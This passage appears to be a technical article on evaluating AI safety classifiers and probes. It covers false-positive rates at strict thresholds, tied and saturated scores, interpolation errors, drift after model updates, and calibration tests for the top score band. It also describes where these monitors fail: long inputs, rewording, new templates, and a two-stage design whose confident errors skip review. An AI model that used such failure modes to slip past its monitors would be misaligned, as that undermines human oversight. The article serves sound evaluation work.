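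Reasoning lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate in all nine models that Chegini and colleagues tested for safety classification, by between 2 and 26 percentage points. The fine-tuned classifier had the largest drop, while the same Llama model without fine-tuning fell only from 31.8% to 29.5%. Three models built for reasoning, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1, lost between 18 and 24 points.

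There were also exceptions on individual test sets. In a second task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6% on medical questions about Covid. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers at a threshold of 0.5, so the threshold needed little tightening to reach 1%. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%. On the safety test sets, averaging mostly brought recall back to about the level without reasoning, so it was little better than turning reasoning off.

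### Errors that look certain

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors were less extreme. To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each word or word fragment and recorded the probability that the text was unsafe. The average probability for harmless cases that the model ended up flagging rose steadily to nearly 1.

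Reasoning lowers recall at a 1% false-positive rate when it lifts harmless cases above harmful ones. Extreme scores alone can't explain the loss, because pushing every score towards 0 or 1 without changing their order would leave recall the same. If the scores above 0.5 contained no information about which flags were right, cutting the classifier's false-positive rate from 15.3% to 1% would cut its recall in the same proportion, from 76.9% to about 5%. The measured recall of 13.8% is better than that, but the classifier still ranked the flagged cases poorly.

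In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found even more extreme scores in a classifier that checks chatbot answers and images. It writes about 238 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning before each verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na compared it with ResponseGuard, a smaller classifier that gives a score without reasoning. On harmful answers, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were nearly the same (76.6 for the reasoning classifier and 77.3 for ResponseGuard). ResponseGuard's scores were spread more evenly, which leaves room to adjust the threshold, but Na doesn't give its recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so the size of its advantage there is unknown.

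Na also had the reasoning classifier judge the same cases repeatedly. Its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases, which Na takes as a sign that the reasoning contributes little. But 2.5% is a lot at a strict threshold. Nearly all scores are at zero or one, so a changed verdict usually means the score jumped from one end of the scale to the other. Some harmless cases may therefore get the highest score on one run and the lowest on the next.

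### Tied scores and interpolated rates

When many scores are identical, a low false-positive rate may be possible only by flagging nothing. Suppose 60 of 1,000 harmless cases and 900 of 1,000 harmful cases score exactly 1. A threshold of 1 flags 6% of the harmless cases, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore zero, although the classifier catches 90% of harmful cases at a 6% rate.

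This happened in an early privacy experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020). About 3,500 records from outside the training data had a loss of exactly zero, so the simple attack described above couldn't have a false-positive rate below about 33%.

A model also produces ties when asked to state its confidence, because it uses only a small set of numbers. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a confidence from 0 to 100 without letting it reason, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was zero on five of the nine safety test sets. The stated confidences ranked cases much as the model's internal probabilities did, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but they were too coarse for a strict threshold.

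Rounding can create ties that the model didn't produce. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Na ran all the models in this format, so rounding may have added to the pile-up of scores. Storing log-odds at higher precision avoids the problem.

Software can hide ties by interpolating, which means drawing a straight line between two measured points. In the example with 60 tied cases, a line from zero to the point with a 6% false-positive rate and 90% recall gives 15% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator could achieve that only by flagging a random one in six of the tied cases, which would be hard to defend when flagged users lose their accounts.

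Interpolating between threshold values is a plain error. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found this error in the published results for DonkeyRail, a classifier for AI agents that handle email. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the messages the agent has read and flags replies that copy too much, because copied text may contain instructions that spread from agent to agent. DonkeyRail had 21 configurations, which paired each of three classifier types with seven combinations of text-similarity measures.

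One configuration was a decision tree with a single split, which can give only two scores. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags every case with the higher score, and Xiao counted 23 such cases among 1,500 harmless ones, or 1.5%. The published figure was 50% because the evaluation software had no measurement at exactly 0.5 and interpolated linearly between the rates at the higher score (1.5%) and the lower score (100%). Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations and changed either that rate or recall in all of them. The mistake did not affect the AUC, so it could not be detected from the AUC.

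The error for this tree was unusually large because its two scores were far apart. For a classifier that used all three similarity measures and gave many different scores, the published rate was 2.16% and the correct rate was 1.93%. A reasoning classifier with nearly all its scores at zero or one is much more like the tree. Counting the flags at the threshold the operator will use avoids this error.

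### How few errors a 1% rate allows

On a small test set, a 1% false-positive rate may mean that only one or two harmless cases were flagged. Chegini and colleagues don't state how many harmless cases their test sets contain, but their published accuracy, recall and false-positive rates fit the counts below for eight of the nine sets.

| Test set | Harmless cases | False flags allowed at 1% | False flags allowed at 0.1% | Expected rate on new cases at the "0.1%" threshold |
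|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 24 | 2 | 0.12% |
| BeaverTails | 1,288 | 12 | 1 | 0.16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 11 | 1 | 0.17% |
| SafeRLHF | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.20% |
| WildGuard prompts | 971 | 9 | 0 | 0.10% |
| XSTest responses | 368 | 3 | 0 | 0.27% |
| HarmBench | 329 | 3 | 0 | 0.30% |
| Aegis | 127 | 1 | 0 | 0.78% |

On the last four sets, a limit of 0.1% allows no false flags, so the threshold has to be above the highest harmless score. A single harmful case mislabeled as harmless could determine the result. Even at 1%, the zero recall on XSTest means only that at least four harmless cases scored at least as high as every harmful one. Four cases are weak evidence for the difference between zero and the 78.2% that the same model achieved without reasoning, although the drop in the average across nine sets is much harder to attribute to chance.

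The last column shows the bias from choosing a threshold on the test set. If the limit allows $k$ false flags among $N$ harmless cases, the threshold goes just above the $(k+1)$-th highest harmless score. By the ranking law from the section on sample sizes, the threshold's expected false-positive rate on new cases is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. For ToxicChat at 1%, this is 25 ÷ 2,492, almost exactly 1%. For Aegis at 0.1%, it is 1 ÷ 128, nearly eight times the stated rate.

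Averages over test sets are also optimistic because each set gets its own threshold, chosen to flag 1% of that set's harmless cases. An operator usually has one threshold for all traffic, which would flag more than 1% of some kinds of harmless text and less than 1% of others.

Choosing the best of many classifiers by their test results makes the problem worse. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a classifier, each with a true false-positive rate of 1%, and tests them all on 368 harmless cases. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one version makes no errors. In practice, versions of the same classifier share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

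The usual remedy is to set the threshold on one sample and measure the false-positive rate on another. Karne set classifiers' thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, or 100 false flags. One classifier then flagged 1.4% of 2,000 other prompts, about 28 instead of the expected 20. That gap could still be chance, but a difference like this would not show up if the same prompts were used to set the threshold and test it.

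### Ordinary prompts, near misses and long inputs

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports separate rates for different kinds of harmless input. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built probes that use the internal activity of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on ordinary short prompts and on ordinary coding requests surrounded by so much program code that the inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also used near misses, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach worked. The near misses included single prompts and conversations with several turns.

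| Classifier | Short ordinary | Long ordinary | Short near misses | Multi-turn near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| "MultiMax" probe with 20 parts | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |

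The first three probes have nearly the same false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts, but their rates on long ones range from 0.5% to 82.1%. The MultiMax probe's score depends on the highest-scoring token for each of its parts, and a long input has many more tokens that could score high. If one harmless token in a million triggered a flag, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of a false flag and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem but dilutes the signal from real attacks, and the averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks.

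A test set with few long inputs would hide the problem. If long inputs made up 1% of harmless traffic, the MultiMax probe's overall false-positive rate would be 1.9%, and more than 40% of its false positives would come from that 1%. Repeated checks during a long answer can have a similar effect. When Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence, with a threshold of about 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

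The rates in the table also rest on different amounts of data. The test included 33,132 short ordinary prompts but only 812 long ones. The near-miss percentages are consistent with about 149 single prompts and 61 conversations, so the 11.5% rate for conversations represents seven cases. Even with no false positives on the 33,132 short prompts, the upper confidence bound would be about 9 in 100,000, well above the running example's 1 in 100,000.

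Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data that they deliberately made different from the test data. The ordinary test prompts were all about coding, and none of the ordinary validation prompts were. In choosing a threshold, they weighted errors on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as errors on near misses, because they considered occasional flags on near misses acceptable. That seems reasonable when a flag only blocks a reply, but if a flag can close an account, the error rate needs to be much lower for the security students and professionals who write near-miss prompts.

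Retraining can also raise the false-positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even when the rate on ordinary prompts stays low. Karne tested classifiers on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words, like a question about how to "kill" a computer process. An existing classifier flagged 0.4% of them. After further training on harmful requests and ordinary prompts, it flagged 13.7% of them but only 0.6% of ordinary prompts. Another version, trained on harmful requests that included indirectly worded ones, flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts in their original wording and 16.1% when the same prompts were worded indirectly.

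### Extreme scores that skip the second check

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a two-stage classifier. The classifier passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above an upper threshold, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the researchers caution that the margins of error are wide.

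Because the language model reviews only the cases where the probe is unsure, nothing checks the probe's most confident false positives. If the top score band in the ten-million-conversation example lay above the upper threshold, all 100 false flags in it would go uncorrected. This design suits a system that blocks replies, but for more serious actions it makes more sense to send the highest scores to a second check, since there are few of them. Without that check, the top band's error rate is the probe's own, and the improvement in the combined classifier's average error doesn't measure it.

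### New templates and new model versions

Splitting one collection of cases at random doesn't show what happens when the traffic changes. Xiao set a threshold for DonkeyRail just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate email replies. That allowed up to three false flags, but there were none, so the top four scores must have been identical. On another 192 legitimate replies, based on new request templates and message formats, the same threshold flagged 15 (7.8%). When a different language model wrote the replies, a threshold set in the same way flagged none of the 192 replies used to set it, but 69 of the 192 based on new templates and formats (35.9%). Each group of 192 came from only 24 templates, so it contained far fewer than 192 independent tests.

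The classifier's inputs can also change when the cases stay the same. For example, updating a language model alters the internal activity that a probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model while keeping the probe and threshold. They repeatedly split the harmless prompts at random, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

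The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons, because the updates shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts but mostly preserved their order. A team that monitored only the AUC would have missed the increase to 15%. In a wider set of comparisons, a check based on the AUC detected 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check that estimated that rate from the new scores of stored harmless prompts detected 91.8%.

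The same prompts can be used to reset the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim rescored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores, which returned the average false-positive rate to 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. This needs no new labels, but at a target of 1 in 100,000 it would require a very large number of harmless prompts.

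## Testing the calibration of the highest scores

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures ranking, not calibration, and a classifier can be good at either without the other. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, among all cases with a given score $s$, the harmful share is $s$:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

A classifier that gave every conversation in the ten-million example a score of 0.00001, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish between any two conversations.

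### Expected calibration error

Few cases have exactly the same score, so researchers sort cases into bins and compare averages. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, define as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of cases, conf is the average confidence in the bin, and acc is the share of its cases that the classifier got right. For a bin of flags, conf is the mean score and acc is the precision.

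The ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of conversations, so a tiny bin hardly affects it. In the ten-million example, the top score band holds about 150 conversations, or 0.0015% of the total. If their mean score is 0.995 and a third of them are harmful, the gap is 66 percentage points, but it adds only 0.000015 × 0.66, or about 0.00001, to the ECE. Published ECEs for safety classifiers mostly lie between 0.02 and 0.5, so correcting every score in the top band would barely change the result.

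Many papers also define confidence as the probability of whichever label the classifier chose. A flag scored 0.995 and an unflagged case scored 0.005 then both have a confidence of 0.995 and fall in the same bin. If most harmless conversations score below 0.01, the bin contains millions of correct decisions along with the 150 flags. Its accuracy then rises above 99.99%, and the gap disappears.

### Tests for the top score band

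The obvious remedy is to leave out everything below the band. A calibrated classifier should be wrong about a flag with score $s$ with probability $1-s$, so the expected number of errors above a threshold $t$ is

$$E = \sum_{i:\,s_i \ge t} (1 - s_i)$$

The analyst divides $E$ by the number of errors that reviewers find. A ratio near 1 is consistent with calibration, and a ratio far below 1 means that the scores are too high. In the ten-million example, $E$ is 0.75 and there are 100 errors, so the ratio is 0.0075.

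Bank supervisors make the same comparison between predicted and actual loan defaults. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, found that EU banks' predicted default rates for small and medium-sized companies were on average 1.5 times the observed rates. But at about a tenth of the banks, the predicted rate was half the observed rate or less. The average did not show this because other banks' predictions were too high. Within a top score band, overestimates for some harm categories or languages could likewise offset underestimates for others.

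A reliability diagram plots the observed harmful share in each bin against the bin's mean score, so a calibrated classifier's points lie near the diagonal. On an ordinary axis, the scores from 0.99 to 1 occupy only the last hundredth of the width. On a log-odds scale, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 lie at about 2.2, 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, so each tenfold drop in the predicted error rate takes up about the same space.

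Each point also needs an error bar showing how much it could vary by chance. Suppose reviewers check 200 flags with a mean score of 0.995 and find five false positives. The observed harmful share is 97.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 94.3% to 99.2%, which excludes the predicted 99.5%. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* instead puts the bars around the prediction, using resampling to show how much the observed share would vary if the scores were calibrated. For these 200 flags, a calibrated classifier would produce at most three false positives about 98% of the time, so the bar would run from 98.5% to 100%. The observed 97.5% falls below it.

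The choice of bins can change how well calibrated the scores appear. To avoid binning, the analyst can rank the flags from the highest score down and plot the running total of observed errors minus expected errors. A steady climb indicates overconfidence and shows at which scores it begins.

A count test gives the probability of finding so many errors by chance. The 200 flags predict one error (200 × 0.005). If the scores are calibrated and the errors independent, the number of errors approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and

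$$P(\text{5 or more}) \approx 1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{24}\right) \approx 0.4\%$$

This is strong evidence that the scores are too high. The Jeffreys test, a Bayesian variant that bank supervisors also use, gives about 0.14% for the same counts.

Standard chi-square tests don't work here because one expected error is far too few. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, compared about 30 tests and explains that the chi-square approximation needs enough expected successes and failures in every group. For these 200 flags, Pearson's chi-square formula would give a p-value of about 0.006%, about 60 times smaller than the exact binomial p-value of 0.35%. Ebrahim also found that many of the tests did not give valid conclusions on real data, and recommends inspecting calibration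 plots alongside them.

Even the exact count test often misses moderate faults. At the usual 5% level, it rejects calibration only if at least four of 200 flags are wrong. If the band's true error rate were 1%, twice the predicted rate, the test would detect the fault only about 14% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, ten times the predicted rate, the test would almost always detect it. Finding no errors is weak evidence of calibration, because a calibrated classifier would produce that result only 37% of the time and the upper confidence bound on the share of wrong flags would still be 1.5%, three times the predicted rate.

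*EVEREST* (2026), a study of a solar flare forecasting system, concludes too much from such a result. The system gave eight test windows a probability above 0.8, and all eight contained a strong flare. The paper calls the model "highly trustworthy" in this range. But with only eight forecasts, all correct, the upper bound on the share that are wrong is still 31%, and a calibrated forecaster with the same average probability (0.81) would get all eight right about 19% of the time.

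### Five errors from one template

The count test's figure of 0.4% assumes that the five errors are independent. They may not be if reviewers find that all five conversations use the same role-playing template.

If errors in this band always came in groups of five, a calibrated classifier would still average one error per 200 flags, and therefore one group per five samples. The chance of at least one group in a given sample would be $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or 18%, so the same five errors would be quite compatible with calibrated scores. In practice nobody knows how the errors are grouped, and the true probability could lie between these two figures or outside them. The cluster corrections described earlier apply here too.

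The template is still a fault that the operator should fix. The classifier gave five conversations scores of around 0.995 and was wrong about all of them, and it will probably be wrong about the next one. Calibration is averaged over all the cases in a band, so the band can pass the test even if the scores for one kind of conversation are badly wrong.

Casellina and colleagues measured how much correlation between defaults affects calibration tests for loans. Companies tend to default together in a recession, and a bad year often follows another bad year. A binomial count test, which ignores both patterns, flagged the default probabilities as too low for 16.7% of the banks' lending to smaller companies. When the researchers corrected for both kinds of correlation, the figure fell to about 3%. They consider false alarms less worrying for a supervisor than missed faults, but note that needless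 recalibration is costly and can make models unstable. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) had concluded that no really powerful calibration tests existed and that correlation seemed to rule out developing any.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A classifier's scores are calibrated only for a particular population. When the base rate changes from $b_0$ in the calibration data to $b$ in live traffic, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability $p$ for a score $s$:

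$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{b_0/(1-b_0)}$$

A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If half the calibration data were harmful, the prior odds in that data were 1 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the prior odds are 1/99,999, so the corrected odds are 99/99,999 and the probability of harm is about 0.1%. The table applies the formula to other scores calibrated on half-harmful data.

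| Score | Base rate 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

Some classifiers can't produce scores high enough for the last column. ResponseGuard, which Na built, limits its log-odds to between −10 and 10, so its highest score is 0.99995. If that score were calibrated on data that was half harmful, it would correspond to an 18% probability of harm at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

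The formula works only if the scores were calibrated on the test data. The top band in the ten-million example contains 50% of harmful conversations and 0.001% of harmless ones. On half-harmful test data, 99.998% of its flags would be correct, so a mean score of 0.995 would be too low. On live traffic, only a third of its flags are correct, so the same score is far too high. Applying the correction to 0.995 gives about 0.2%, far below the actual one third, because 0.995 was not the right probability for the test data.

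The correction also assumes that the test set and live traffic differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless cases, and that the scores within each group have the same distribution in both. This assumption is often false. If the test set's harmless cases are mostly near misses, which the classifier flags more often than ordinary conversations, the corrected probability will be too low. If live traffic contains a misleading template that the test set lacks, the corrected probability may be too high.

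### Recalibrating with few errors

An operator can fit a new relationship between scores and outcomes on labeled cases instead of assuming that the old scores were calibrated. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every score's log-odds by a number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1.

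Pinneri and Louizos fitted a temperature of 5, the highest their procedure allowed, for Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. This lowered a score of 0.99 to 0.71 and reduced the ECE on one test set from 0.256 to 0.174. The method can also make calibration worse, as it did for Granite Guardian 2B, an IBM classifier that was already fairly well calibrated. Its fitted temperature was 1.13, and its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.056.

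Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every score, so a temperature that suits the middle of the range may be wrong at the top. Na reports that a single temperature reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%, but ECE is an average over all scores and could fall that much even if calibration above 0.99 got worse. No positive temperature can move a score across 0.5, so temperature scaling also can't correct for a large change in the base rate, such as one that should lower a score of 0.99 to 0.001.

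Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, adds a second parameter:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = a + c\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $a = 0$, this is temperature scaling with $c = 1/T$. With $c = 1$ and $a = -11.5$, it is the correction from half-harmful data to a base rate of 1 in 100,000. If the fit uses the whole range of scores, the probabilities at the top come from a straight line determined mostly by lower scores, which ignores any template that behaves differently at the top. If the fit uses only top-band flags and reviewers found no errors among them, the fitted probabilities can go to 100%. John Platt's original version prevents this by making the labels slightly less certain, but the error rate then reflects that adjustment more than the data.

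Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It ranks the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a smaller share of harmful cases than the group just below it, the method merges the two. It repeats this until the share never falls from one group to the next higher one, so the estimated probability of harm rises in steps.

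When there are few errors, the top step of an isotonic regression is unreliable. Suppose the 60 highest-scoring flags in a sample are all harmful and the next one down is harmless. Isotonic regression then assigns a probability of 100% to every score above that error, although 60 correct flags are compatible with an error share of up to 4.9%. If the highest-scoring flag is harmless instead, the regression pools it with the flags below it, which lowers the probability for all of them. Each step also gives many cases the same probability, which creates ties like those in saturated scores.

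None of these methods can make up for missing labels. In the running example, collecting enough reviewed flags to support an error share of 0.1% in the top band would take 200 million conversations.

Good calibration on one kind of input may not carry over to others. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents using tools and on cases judged against a written policy. Every public classifier tested had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of three unfamiliar test sets. PolicyGuard-4B, built to detect policy violations, had an ECE of 0.08 on one policy test set and 0.45 on the agent records. For the team's own small classifier, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE across the three sets from 0.30 to 0.18, and penalizing overconfidence during training reduced it to 0.08.

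### Confident errors in LLaDA-Guard and Qwen3Guard

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured confident errors separately from ECE. Their classifier, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can fill them in when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Converting the score into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so if only 1 in 100,000 texts were unsafe, the operator would have to subtract 11.5 from the score first.

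The researchers compared LLaDA-Guard with classifiers that predict the label, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked cases slightly better, with an average area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) of 94.1%, against 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard. But it was less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.138 over seven test sets, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard. It also had a substantially higher overconfident error rate, which is the share of all test cases that a classifier gets wrong with confidence above 90%.

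This rate is more informative than ECE about extreme mistakes. It adds the missed harmful cases with scores below 0.1 to the false flags with scores above 0.9 and divides the total by the size of the whole test set, so it isn't the error rate of a top score band. A classifier could have a high rate and no false flags above 0.9 if all its confident errors were missed cases. The results do show that a classifier can rank well and still make confident errors.

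Log loss exposes a similar problem. It averages $-\ln q$ over all cases, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. A mistake with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, one with 99.99% confidence has a loss of 9.2, and a score of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 had a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard 8B (0.127), but its average log loss was 1.69, against 0.48 for Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for LLaDA-Guard. By this measure, Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than answering 0.5 every time, probably because it made some errors with extremely high confidence.

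Individual false flags can have equally extreme scores. The classifier WildGuard wrongly flagged only one of about 113 harmless prompts that each contained two words typical of attacks on language models, but it did so with 99.4% confidence. LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

LLaDA-Guard had the best calibration on average but not on every test set. Qwen3Guard 8B had a lower ECE on BeaverTails, and Llama Guard 3 had less than half LLaDA-Guard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation set. ECE values from different papers may not be comparable. For Qwen3Guard's smallest model on the OpenAI set, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 0.288 and an F1 score of 66%, while Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 0.045 and an F1 score of 79%. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, so the two teams may have converted its output into labels differently.

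### Scores that change with the wording

A classifier's score for a single response can also change substantially when the response is reworded. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and scored the paraphrases with six public safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a 0.79 probability of harm, but gave "Prevent any unauthorized access" only 0.10.

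The researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase moved a response across the 0.5 threshold. This happened to less than 1% of the responses that a classifier had confidently judged safe, but to between 36% and 75% of the responses with a harm score of 0.75 or higher, depending on the classifier.

These percentages probably rest on very few responses, since several match fractions such as 3 out of 4 or 5 out of 14. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The same language model wrote and checked them, and in a separate test, human raters judged only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted to be close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92%. These results show that a high score can depend on phrasing, but they don't give a false-positive rate for scores above 0.99.

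Calibration tests don't detect this instability. If 99% of cases scored 0.99 are harmful, the scores are calibrated, even if rewording many of those cases would have produced 0.4. Because a top score band contains few flags, an operator could score several paraphrases of each flagged conversation and send those whose scores vary widely to a reviewer. Similar scores across paraphrases would be weak evidence that the flag is right, because the paraphrases all share the same subject, which may be causing the high scores.

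Pinneri and Louizos also trained the classifiers to score paraphrases alike. They argue that consistency and calibration are deeply linked, but their evidence is mixed. Expected calibration error fell by 28% and 35% in the two Llama Guard models but rose in both Granite Guardian models. Temperature scaling can't move any score across 0.5, so it can't flip a label. The rate of flipped labels among ShieldGemma's ambiguous cases still fell from 50% to 3%, because scaling changed which cases counted as ambiguous.

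### Whether a ranking is enough

An operator doesn't need probabilities to estimate how often the top flags are wrong. If reviewers find five errors in 200 flags, the estimated error share is 2.5% whether the classifier scored those cases 0.995 or 7 out of 10. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't change which cases are flagged, as long as the operator adjusts the threshold to match. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests starting with the yes-or-no flag and then using the scores for logging, routing and human-review queues, and a good ranking can be enough for all of these.

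Fixed thresholds can make a better-calibrated system look like a better detector. *A Free Knob* (2026) examines benchmarks for forecasts of rare events, such as extreme rainfall, that count how often a forecast passes a fixed level. Recalibrating each system separately on held-out data removed between 88% and 106% of one system's published advantage over the simpler model it was built on. In other comparisons, recalibration revealed a hidden advantage. A difference in calibration may also explain part of LLaDA-Guard's higher F1 than Qwen3Guard 8B at a threshold of 0.5 (84.9% to 82.8%), since LLaDA-Guard ranked cases slightly less well. Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate avoids this problem.

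Pham and colleagues argue that probabilities do matter, because a system uses them to decide whether to block a case, pass it or send it for review. Confident errors then escape review, while correct decisions with low confidence fill the queue. Their calibration training raised the share of unfamiliar cases that the classifier decided without review from 34–42% to 73–78%. But the classifier without this training was more accurate on the cases it decided, and an operator could have let it decide more cases by lowering the cutoff. The result mainly shows that calibration makes it easier to reuse a cutoff on new kinds of input, which is useful when there are no labels for setting a new one.

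Probabilities are also useful for comparing scores across harm categories, combining classifiers, and weighing wrong actions against missed harms. For each use, a developer has to know what population the probabilities describe. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes OpenAI's current moderation scores as calibrated, whereas OpenAI's earlier documentation warned against reading the scores as probabilities. Even if the current scores are calibrated on OpenAI's data, a developer whose traffic has a different base rate would have to correct them. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks the company to publish the thresholds it uses for flagging, because users currently have to guess them.

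For the most serious actions, the measured error rate seems more important than a calibrated score. Testing whether a score of 0.995 is calibrated requires labels for the flags near that score, and those labels already give the error rate. A calibrated score also distinguishes between flags within the band, but five errors in 200 flags provide little data to support those distinctions. If the base rate changes, the operator can update the band's precision from its measured recall and false-positive rate without calibrated scores.

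## Live traffic and reviewed samples

The makers of a test set choose its mix of harmful and harmless cases. Live traffic has the mix the classifier will handle in use, but it is unlabeled. An operator can count flags immediately but needs reviewers to find out which are wrong, and reviewers also make mistakes.

### What the flag rate shows

A classifier in shadow deployment scores live traffic without acting on it, so its mistakes don't harm users and its flags don't change how they behave. If it blocked requests, a user might rephrase a blocked request several times and trigger another flag with each attempt.

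The main result is the flag rate, $F$. With $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

$$F = b\,r + (1-b)\,f$$

False flags can't outnumber all flags, so $f$ is at most $F/(1-b)$. When harm is very rare, this limit is almost equal to the flag rate. In the ten-million example, the flag rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.1009% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. In the top score band, the flag rate is 0.0015% and the false-positive rate is 0.001%. The limit is proportionally looser there because a third of the flags are correct.

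Live traffic can put an upper limit on a classifier's false-positive rate without any labels. If a classifier flagged fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations over a month, its false-positive rate for that month was also below about 1 in 100,000, even if every flag was wrong. Supporting the same figure with a test set takes at least 300,000 harmless cases.

Precision is $b\,r/F$, where $b$ is the fraction of conversations that are harmful, $r$ is recall, and $F$ is the flag rate. Neither $b$ nor $r$ can be calculated from the flag rate alone. A flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flags in ten million conversations. Every flag could be right if 5,000 of the conversations were harmful, but at least 98% of the flags would be wrong if only 100 were. Flagging one conversation in 2,000 at random would give the same flag rate.

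A flag rate can be low because the classifier has stopped working. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models to score prompts for harm and limited each response to 16 tokens. Hidden reasoning used up those tokens, and none of the models returned a valid score in 100 attempts. If the monitoring software records an empty response as a safe score, a classifier that fails this way has a flag rate of zero.

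### Anthropic's two traffic figures

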